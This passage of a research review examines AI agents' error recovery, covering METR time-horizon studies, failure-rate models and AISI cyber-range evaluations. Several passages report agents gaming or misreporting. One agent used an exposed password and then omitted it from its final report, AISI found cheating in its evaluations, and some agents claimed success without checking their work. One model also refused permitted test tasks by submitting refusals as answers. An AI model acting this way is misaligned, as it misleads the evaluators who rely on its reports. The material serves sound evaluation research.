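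*CUADebug* (2026) comes closer to testing the diagnosis itself. It compares a model's account of a failure with root causes that people marked, then uses the account to guide a new attempt. This guidance improved the results, mostly in tests on failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the methods compared differed in more than the diagnosis, so the improvement cannot be credited to the diagnosis alone.

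## METR's time-horizon studies: recovery over long tasks

When agents in ReInBench recovered from an error, they usually did so within two or three steps. A task that would take a person a whole day gives an agent many more chances to go wrong, and more later work can depend on an early mistake. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studies how agents cope as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) is motivated by the observation that agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. METR's main measure, the time horizon, doesn't track recovery directly, but METR has attributed part of the rise in time horizons to better recovery.

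### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longest, rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

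Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so two successes in one hour and four hours make it a two-hour task. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length. Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored each run as a success or a failure. For each agent, the researchers fitted a logistic curve:

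p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the ratio is five, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

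A one-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

The human completion times already include some recovery. If someone spends 20 minutes on a wrong approach and then fixes it, those minutes count toward the task's length. But failed attempts are not counted, and on the two sets of longer tasks, 272 of 558 human attempts failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

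### From minutes to many hours

In the 2025 paper, time horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling roughly every seven months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally because the benchmark has few very long tasks, many of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses, and the best models now solve most of the benchmark.

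In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. A larger update followed in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the November update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

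A tenfold rise in the horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AI systems, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. An agent could therefore have gone from 3 to 30 minutes with only a modest improvement in its ability to avoid or repair errors.

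### Failed runs by an older and a newer model

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to improvements in reliability, adaptation to mistakes, reasoning and tool use. To see what had changed, they read 31 randomly chosen failed runs by GPT-4 1106, a model from late 2023, and 32 by o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released about a year later. They gave each run one label.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
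|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

GPT-4 failed by repeating actions that had already failed in 39% of its runs, compared with 6% for o1. The samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference that large. This suggests that o1, the newer model, was less likely to get stuck in a loop.

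It is weaker evidence that o1 was better at recovering. All the runs are failures, and o1's came from harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones. The number of runs in which the agent gave up too early also doubled. If many of those runs ended after a setback, o1 may often have quit where GPT-4 would have kept repeating itself. Together, the two labels cover about as many of o1's failures (18) as of GPT-4's (20). DeployBench found a similar contrast between two much newer models. After a failed command, Gemini-3.1-Pro mostly looped, while Grok-4.20 stopped about a third of the time.

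Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents still struggled to work without clear feedback and to look for relevant information themselves, both of which an agent must do to catch a silent error. The researchers scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones.

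### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. An agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Success would then halve every time the task grew by h:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. To find its 80% horizon in minutes, set 2^(−t/60) equal to 0.8, which gives

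t = 60 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 19 minutes

The agent could reach 99% success only on tasks no longer than about 52 seconds. A half-life like this would arise if a long task were a chain of small parts, the agent had to get every part right, and it was equally likely to fail at each one.

Recovery affects this model through the rate of failure. An error that the agent repairs in time doesn't end the run, so only unrepaired errors matter. Suppose the agent makes e serious errors per hour of task length, recovers from a share r of them, and fails the task whenever it doesn't recover. Its rate of fatal errors is e(1 − r), and its horizon in hours is

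h = ln 2 / (e(1 − r))

A careful agent that makes an average of one serious error per hour and recovers from 30% of such errors has a horizon of 59 minutes, the same as a careless agent that makes seven per hour and recovers from 90%. To double its horizon, the careless agent has to raise its recovery rate from 90% to 95%, while the careful one has to go from 30% to 65%. If an agent already fixes most of its errors, a small improvement in recovery can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can complete.

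Real agents are more complicated than this. Some unrepaired errors are harmless, as in some ReInBench runs. Repairs also take time, and one mistake can cause several more.

### Does the failure rate fall during a run?

The main published objection to Ord's model is that the failure rate isn't constant. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay by a co-author of METR's paper, reports that when researchers fit the rate to the data, it goes down as the task goes on. Gus Hamilton tested this by adding an exponent k to the formula:

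S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and Ord accepted the correction. METR's published figures also suggest a falling rate. A constant rate would put the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was between a sixth and a quarter.

The table compares the predictions for an agent with a one-hour horizon. The logistic column uses an assumed 80% horizon one-fifth as long.

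| Length of task | Constant rate | Falling rate, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |

If an agent's failure rate falls during a task, the agent is less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts and much more likely to finish long ones. This matters for safety because an agent that finishes an eight-hour task one time in ten can try it ten times.

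The fits use final results on tasks of different lengths, not the time at which each run failed. They therefore can't establish that agents become more reliable during a run, or get better at recovering once they have learned the environment. If tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, the failure rate will seem to fall even if it is constant within every task.

For example, suppose an agent has a 15-minute horizon on half the tasks and a four-hour horizon on the other half. It will succeed on about 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 45% success at one hour would give only 20% at two. The apparent improvement comes from the easier half of the tasks, since the agent fails nearly all the harder ones at either length.

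Tasks of similar length vary a great deal in how hard they are for an agent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Ord's formula gives it a 40% to 63% chance on each of these tasks. With six runs per task, METR's current number, it should have succeeded every time on at most about 7% of them and failed every time on at most about 5%. The horizon therefore depends more on which tasks an agent can do at all than on luck within a run.

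Fithian's result is also hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate. At a constant rate, an agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed on 98% of two-minute tasks and 71% of half-hour tasks, but tasks across that range were about equally hard for the AI systems.

People's success seems to fall even more slowly with task length than agents' does. Hamilton's k for people was about 0.4, which means that a person would do better on very long tasks than an agent with the same 50% horizon. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting subtasks they got wrong earlier. If so, recovery would be an important remaining difference between people and agents. Ord's other explanation was that the human figures combine people of different ability, which can slow the apparent decline in the same way as combining easy and hard tasks.

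### Why long tasks might be harder

The essay on long tasks offers five explanations, one of which is a constant chance of error at each step. Its author thinks accumulated chance errors are definitely part of the explanation, but they can't easily explain why the same model has different horizons in different fields. The author also warns against assuming that an hour of human work always corresponds to the same number of agent steps.

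A model's earlier mistakes may also make later ones more likely. A language model continues the text it is given, so if that text contains several errors, the model may continue the pattern. This is called self-conditioning. Long runs may also put a model in situations unlike those in its training, which probably involved much shorter tasks.

The fitted failure rate falls during a run. If self-conditioning were the main cause, the rate should rise, because each error would make the next more likely. The essay's author suspects that simple versions of this explanation will fail, but variation between tasks could be hiding a rise. In a more direct test by Wang, An and colleagues, inserted failures did only somewhat more harm than neutral text of the same length. This suggests a real but modest effect, at least in short household tasks with three inserted failures, though a day-long run could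 contain far more failures.

Poor management of time and resources would connect long tasks with recovery more closely. A model can write a short function in one go, but to do well on an eight-hour machine-learning experiment, it has to decide how long to pursue an approach. According to the essay, models often misjudge how long their work takes and persist with failing approaches when they should switch. GPT-4's repeated actions may be a simple form of this problem. A better agent would recognise that the approach was wrong even if each command worked.

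The remaining explanations have little to do with recovery. Longer tasks tend to be less well defined and need more judgment about design. Models seem to have less of this judgment than people who are equally good at carrying out a plan, which fits METR's November finding on open-ended work. Longer tasks may also require specialised knowledge, but the essay's author doubts that this explains the results on METR's tasks, because models seem to know the relevant fields well.

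A reader of the essay added that training may never reward a model for making a mistake and then correcting it, so the model can't recover from its first mistake. ReTerm offers some support, since a small model that practiced continuing from its own failed runs got better results even from a clean start. No published experiment has compared all these explanations on the same long tasks, and several could be true at once.

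### Fewer errors or better recovery

A time horizon can't distinguish an agent that makes few mistakes from one that repairs many, because both can have the same rate of fatal errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to being such a pair in ReInBench. They left similar numbers of errors unrepaired, so a measure based only on final results would barely distinguish them. Estimating the horizon more precisely wouldn't help, and neither would using the steepness of the curve, which depends partly on how much the tasks vary.

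Long horizons are still some evidence of recovery. METR excludes tasks that can be split into independent pieces, such as a thousand separate mathematics problems. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem and the agent has to remember what it has tried. An agent could hardly finish many tasks like this without recovering from failed attempts. However, METR observes that agents often write code in one go where a person would work through several versions. An agent may therefore finish a task that takes a person 12 hours with much less debugging than the person would do.

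The software that runs the model, called the harness, also affects the result. METR chooses a harness for each model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks to remove spurious failures. It also limits the time and text that a run can use. An agent that reaches the limit can count as a failure even if it would eventually have recovered, and a wasteful recovery within the limit gets full credit. METR checks whether models had enough text, which reduces the risk of cutting off an agent that would have recovered.

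METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, because they are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their results as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. An automatic test can pass a run that leaves an error in place, as happened in SecondChance. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a horizon measured on them is weak evidence of how an agent would recover in another field. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

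To tell whether agents are recovering better or making fewer errors, researchers would have to record errors and repairs within long runs. Tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for multi-step attacks, provide some of this information when they record how far an agent got before it failed. Kwa and colleagues labeled the reasons for failure in failed runs by GPT-4 and o1, so their labels leave out every run in which an agent made a serious mistake, repaired it and finished the task.

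## Cyber tests: attempts, partial progress and failed runs

A time horizon is based only on whether agents finish their tasks. Some cyber evaluators also count the steps an agent completes before it gets stuck, and a few have read the records of failed runs. Much of this work comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

### What a captured flag leaves out

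In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. A program checks the flag, so each run either succeeds or fails. AISI ran 71 such tasks with no limit on wrong answers. An agent that went straight to the flag got the same score as one that first followed three false leads and submitted 20 wrong flags, while an agent that recovered from every error except the last scored zero.

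*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two out of five runs, because a single success may be luck. An agent with a 10% chance of success per run would meet that threshold only 8% of the time.

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (word fragments) a model can read and write, and this limit also affects the results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in the suite. Without the limit, it always solved the sixth too, so the limit had caused its failures on that task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' 80% time horizon on these tasks from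 about 2 hours to 14.

CTFs also test skills one at a time, which is partly why Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, built a benchmark of longer scenarios. *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or resolve errors they caused.

### Steps and tokens on The Last Ones

On a cyber range, the agent must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network, and the attack has 32 steps, from first exploration of the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The main score is the number of steps completed. The agent learns whether it has finished the whole task, but it gets no feedback from the harness on whether it is getting closer.

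Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

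Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement from 3 to 6. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded about half the time, a gap at least that large would still occur about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. A real improvement is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain.

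The full solves made an earlier assessment out of date. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks, partly because agents failed to recover from simple errors without human help.

An average step count can combine very different runs. The first version completed roughly 220 steps in ten attempts, 96 of them in its three full solves. Its seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Claude Opus 4.6 averaged overall.

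The steps form a chain, so an agent that cannot get past one of them usually cannot reach the later ones. Suppose that all the steps were equally hard and that the agent had the same chance q of eventually getting past each one. Then

chance of a full solve = q³²

An agent that gets stuck on 3.7% of steps (q = 96.3%) has a 30% chance of a full solve. Getting stuck on 1.6% of steps instead (q = 98.4%) would double that chance to 60%. As with a time horizon, the improvement could come from fewer errors or from better recovery. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide.

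The step record helps locate failures. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a test of attacking industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network. AISI therefore did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The ranges also have no active defenders, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would trigger a security alert. On a real network, an agent that tried 50 variants of a failed action might alert the defenders long before it found one that worked. An agent that recovers by retrying blindly therefore probably does better on The Last Ones than it would against a defended target.

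### Diagnosis, persistence or chance

Agents tend to complete more steps on The Last Ones when they have more tokens, and no model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million. The extra tokens can raise the number of completed steps in several ways. An agent that is stuck because it has misunderstood the network's layout might discover the mistake and choose another route. It might also keep trying variants until one happens to work, without learning why the others failed. Another agent might have made no serious mistake and only need the tokens for the remaining steps.

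Blind retrying alone can make an agent's success rate rise steeply with its token budget. If each try uses a million tokens and has a 5% chance of working, the agent has a 40% chance of getting past the obstacle within 10 million tokens and a 92% chance within 50 million.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a joint study by AISI and Irregular, reports that until recently many models gained little from larger token budgets because they struggled to keep track of their situation, recover from failures and plan far ahead. Newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These results are consistent with better recovery, but they don't rule out chance. Extra tries would help a newer model with a small chance of success per try much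 more than an older model with almost none.

The amount of work a task requires explains part of the effect. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer, even when only the successful run with the fewest tokens is counted for each task. Some successes therefore come late just because the task is long.

Comparing one long run with several short ones can help separate these explanations. If a long run is only a series of unrelated guesses, ten fresh runs that split the same token budget should do about as well. McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench, a single 10-million-token run solved 65.7% of tasks on average, while ten 1-million-token runs solved 72.0% at least once. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and did better with one long run. It may have learned from earlier work in the run, or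 some tasks may have needed more than a million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues left the cyber tests out of this comparison. On The Last Ones, it would show little about recovery, because no model finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens each would almost certainly all fail, even if the agents made no errors.

More tokens can also bring no progress. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as having levelled off if its score is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the budget. The newer version of Mythos Preview met this definition on The Last Ones. With five runs of 32 steps each, one extra step in a single run would have raised the score too much to meet it. So it appears that no run completed another step after its first 50 million tokens, although some had not finished the range. The agents in those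 unfinished runs may have kept trying, but they didn't recover. AISI reported that the earlier version continued to make progress up to the limit.

Irregular's measure of cost per success takes such wasted effort into account:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

With a very small budget, the cost per success is high because few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or met a problem it cannot solve. The lowest point helps in choosing a budget, but it doesn't show which failed runs contained a repairable mistake.

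Other studies found heavy spending without success. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn software patches into working exploits. Codex and Claude spent the most on one class of flaw, an average of $53.76 and $30.12 per task. They reproduced several of these flaws but never completed an exploit. Outside cybersecurity, *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) classified about 18% of agents' output tokens as waste. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent wasted more output than another agent needed to solve the task.

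### What AISI found in its transcripts

AISI has also read transcripts of agents' runs, and its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) gives four reasons for doing so. A pass rate doesn't show why agents fail. It can hide differences in safety, for example when one of two equally successful agents is more likely to misreport its progress. It doesn't show whether a better harness or better instructions would help. And a software bug in the test can make an agent look less capable than it is.

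The case study covered nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each attempted the 71 CTFs ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. The researchers read a sample of failed runs on ten tasks. They then searched the transcripts for particular phrases and had a language model check the messages in a smaller set of transcripts for refusals and signs of giving up.

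One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It repeatedly submitted refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", as its answer, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Many of these runs were about 800 messages long, so from their length and result alone they would look like persistent but failed attempts at a hard task.

Among the models that did try, one switched back and forth between approaches, one insisted it had tried everything, and one repeated the same tool calls. On the unsolved tasks in the smaller set, three older models wrote that the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. The newest model from each of the two developers almost never did any of these. METR found a similar contrast between GPT-4, which often repeated failed actions, and o1,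 which often gave up early.

AISI's study mainly checked whether its pass rates were valid. It did not measure how often agents diagnosed or repaired an error, and the researchers named error correction as a subject for later work. They also checked only a sample of the language model's labels. AISI has since published more systematic methods in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* and, according to NIST, the US standards agency, in a joint paper with American and other evaluators.

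Evaluators need to read successful runs too, because an agent that cannot overcome an obstacle may find a shortcut the designers did not intend and still be scored as successful. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Failures after finding the right flaw

*Watching Agents Work* (Koyalwar, 2026), published by the security company ProjectDiscovery, examines failed runs in more detail. Koyalwar gave Claude models and four open-weight models 54 usable web targets, with no source code or hints, then read 54 failed runs by hand (the matching numbers are a coincidence). The study deserves more caution than one with several independent reviewers, because it is a vendor's study by a single researcher.

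In 46 of the 54 failures, the agent attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack. Only one failure was clearly due to not finding the flaw. One agent named the correct technique three times in 40 turns and did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack correctly but failed because of a formatting error in one request. A third read the correct server name in a file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server.

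The last two agents had a good idea of the target's weakness but did not work out why their actions were failing. If these cases are typical, much of the difficulty was in recovering from failed actions. However, Koyalwar sorted the failures by whether the agent had reached the right flaw, not by whether it noticed or diagnosed its errors. Reaching the flaw is also weak evidence of careful diagnosis, because the agents usually guessed the type of flaw from a familiar pattern.

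Koyalwar could not determine how many of these failures came from a lack of ability and how many from an unlucky run or a small budget. Two methods of measuring this gave answers that differed about fivefold. Repeating the same run many times would help, since an agent that sometimes completes the attack evidently has the ability.

The successes were also hard to interpret. In half of them, the agent departed from the intended path. The flag could be obtained from six targets without any exploitation, in one case by making an ordinary purchase. In one run, the agent was making progress on the intended attack when it found an exposed password and used that instead. In its final report, it described a normal solution and didn't mention the password. Switching to an easier route can be a sensible way to recover, but here it let the agent avoid the obstacle the task was supposed to test.

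Other benchmarks suggest that discovery is a bigger problem than Koyalwar found. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gave agents hints in stages and recorded the share of web tasks they solved within three attempts. Telling agents which web addresses were vulnerable raised the best results by an average of 12.1%, and more detailed hints added only 3.3%. Different information helped in tasks that begin after an agent has entered a network, where a map of the network added nothing but hints about specific weaknesses added 13.4%.

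*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) also found that some agents failed because they did not understand the flaw. Some quit after testing a few wrong hypotheses. Others retried blindly, ignoring the available feedback and trying arbitrary inputs, often because they could not understand the code. Some agents also claimed success without checking their work.

### Losing track between stages

In a longer attack, an agent must use what it learned at one stage in the next. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The reviewers, five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, looked at experiments from 2025 and 2026 and divided an attack into seven stages.

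The reviewers found that agents could often handle single stages but lost track of information between them. An agent might keep using a password that no longer worked, or remember a valid password but connect it to the wrong account. The reviewers traced most failures to move from one machine to another to outdated information about the network. On one benchmark, only 31% of attempts at the whole process succeeded.

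These mistakes make diagnosis harder because the agent may look for the cause in the wrong place. An agent that believes an old password still works may blame the target or the tool when a login fails. The reviewers also found that agents accepted plausible output as proof that an action had worked, had trouble recovering from failed actions and passed their errors on to other agents. Accepting plausible output as proof is another example of a silent error, and in a long attack the agent may base many later steps on it.

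The review shows that these problems recur across many systems, but it doesn't give a recovery rate. The studies used different agents, targets and budgets, so their results can't be combined into a single rate. Not every system fails in this way. A research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, compared with 3 for the strongest alternative.

Two of the review's recommendations would bring cyber tests closer to SecondChance. The first is that a person or system other than the acting model should check the effects of each action. The second is that test systems should restore every file, account permission and setting that an agent changed, and that evaluators should measure how well this works. AISI's step count doesn't measure restoration, so an agent can complete all 32 steps and leave its mistakes in place.

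### CyberExplorer and rival explanations

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026), formerly CyberExplorer, records more of the process than most cyber tests. It puts 40 vulnerable web services in one environment without telling the agents which to attack or how. One agent lists the services it can find, and the harness then sends teams to explore several of them in parallel.

The agents in a team work one after another. Each has a small budget and passes on its findings and failed attempts. A supervisor model uses these to write a task for the next agent. If three agents fail, a critic model can suggest a change of direction. The table gives results for the six models tested.

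| Model | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Average rounds | Average cost | Agents used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 2 | 315 | $3.71 | 134 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 0 | 116 | $2.01 | 181 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0 | 230 | $4.16 | 110 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 40 | $5.16 | 141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 | 114 | $5.10 | 141 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 346 | $2.05 | 170 |

Rani and colleagues measure correctness by precision, the share of submitted flags that were right, and recall, the share of all 40 flags that the agents found. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest recall, 27.5%, with a precision of 84.6%. GPT-5.2 found 17.5% of the flags and submitted no wrong ones. Low precision can be a sign of guessing, which an ordinary CTF score doesn't measure when submissions are unlimited.

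The efficiency measures include cost, time and the share of explored targets that the agents solved. Rani and colleagues give this share as 64.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, but their own counts of 11 correct flags and 40 explored targets imply 27.5%. They also report that, for every model, fewer than 5% of observations repeated earlier ones. That doesn't rule out blind retry, because an agent that tries slightly different variants can get a new observation each time.

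Rani and colleagues studied coordination by counting the agents used on each target and recording when an agent connected findings from different targets. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, teams used an average of 1.2 to 1.9 agents on targets they solved and 3.8 to 9.3 on targets they didn't. The researchers conclude that calling in more agents is mainly a reaction to uncertainty and rarely leads to recovery. But a team stops as soon as it finds the flag, so it would use more agents on unsolved targets even if each handover helped.

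The same experiment is somewhat better evidence that adding agents doesn't help much. GPT-5.2 solved 25 targets with up to ten agents per target, 22 with up to seven and 24 with up to four. But each agent's budget rose as the number of agents fell, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of handovers. These totals are also far above the 7 correct flags in the main test, so the two parts of the study probably count solved targets differently.

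In one example, a team of agents seemed to reach a diagnosis step by step. The first agent suspected a particular type of flaw, the second confirmed it, and the next two worked out how the target was blocking their attempts. The critic judged that the fourth and fifth agents were stuck and suggested new approaches, and the sixth agent used one of them to get the flag. Rani and colleagues argue that no single agent could have done this on the small budget. But they describe only one successful case and report no comparison with six agents that each started fresh, so the handovers may have contributed less than it seems.

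No score depends on whether an agent considered a second explanation, chose a check that could distinguish the two, or dropped the one that failed. After each session, a judge compares the agent's record with a written solution and marks which stages of the attack it covered, so an agent whose first guess was right could get full marks. Agents have to label each entry they submit, and the labels include "hypothesis" for an untested explanation and "finding" for a confirmed fact. A reader could use the labels to follow how an idea developed. As in ParaRecover, the parallel work covers separate parts of the task, not competing explanations of the same failure.

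## Zero Energy: a cyber range with no planned way in

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range to date. Its designers left no weak route for the agent to find, unlike in earlier AISI ranges such as The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network without human help. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

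### The network and the results

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separate parts, for corporate, management and research systems (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. It started with a network connection and no login credentials, and AISI told it only the goal.

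| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

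Many headlines reported a time of five hours, such as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That figure comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took almost three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it, not human attackers with AI ones.

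GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78%, since a model with that rate would still solve all 12 about 5% of the time. Because the Astra models all had perfect scores, first-attempt success can't show which is better, and they can be compared only on time and cost.

### Why a missing route demands more exploration

When designers plant a route, they guarantee that the task has a solution. They usually use a kind of weakness that attackers already know how to exploit, so an agent can get far by recognising familiar patterns. In the ProjectDiscovery study, for example, agents mostly guessed the type of flaw that way. Zero Energy had no guaranteed solution, because its designers had tried to close every way in. An agent had to find one they had missed.

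This makes a failed action harder to interpret. An agent that fails to exploit a suspected weakness may have carried out a sound idea incorrectly, or the weakness may not exist. The agent has good reason to keep looking for its own mistake on a range with a planted route, but most of the weaknesses it suspects on a hardened network won't exist.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let w be the share of the agent's ideas that are sound, and let m be the chance that the agent's own mistake makes a sound idea fail when first tried. An unsound idea always fails. After one failure, the chance that the idea was sound is

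wm / (wm + 1 − w)

Suppose the agent botches half of its sound ideas, so m is 0.5. If half of its ideas are sound, an idea that has failed once still has a 33% chance of being sound, and the agent should check its work and try again. If only one idea in 20 is sound, the chance is under 3%. Examining every failure would then take up most of the agent's time on ideas that could never work, but dropping each idea after one failure would throw away half of the few sound ones.

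When an action fails, an agent that can easily check whether its own tool worked as intended can drop the idea if the tool worked and repair the tool if it didn't. A blind retry doesn't show which of the two is needed. Knowing why an action failed helps an agent more when there are more unsound ideas.

The lack of a planned route also affects scoring. On The Last Ones, AISI can count how many of the 32 steps an agent completes. Without a known route, designers can still mark milestones, such as control of a particular machine, but they can't list every required step in advance. For the same reason, AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges.

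### Hypotheses, experiments and repaired tools

Zorz quotes AISI's technical report on how the two models attacked the hardened services. The models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", pooled their findings from different systems, and "built or repaired their own tools". AISI takes this as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

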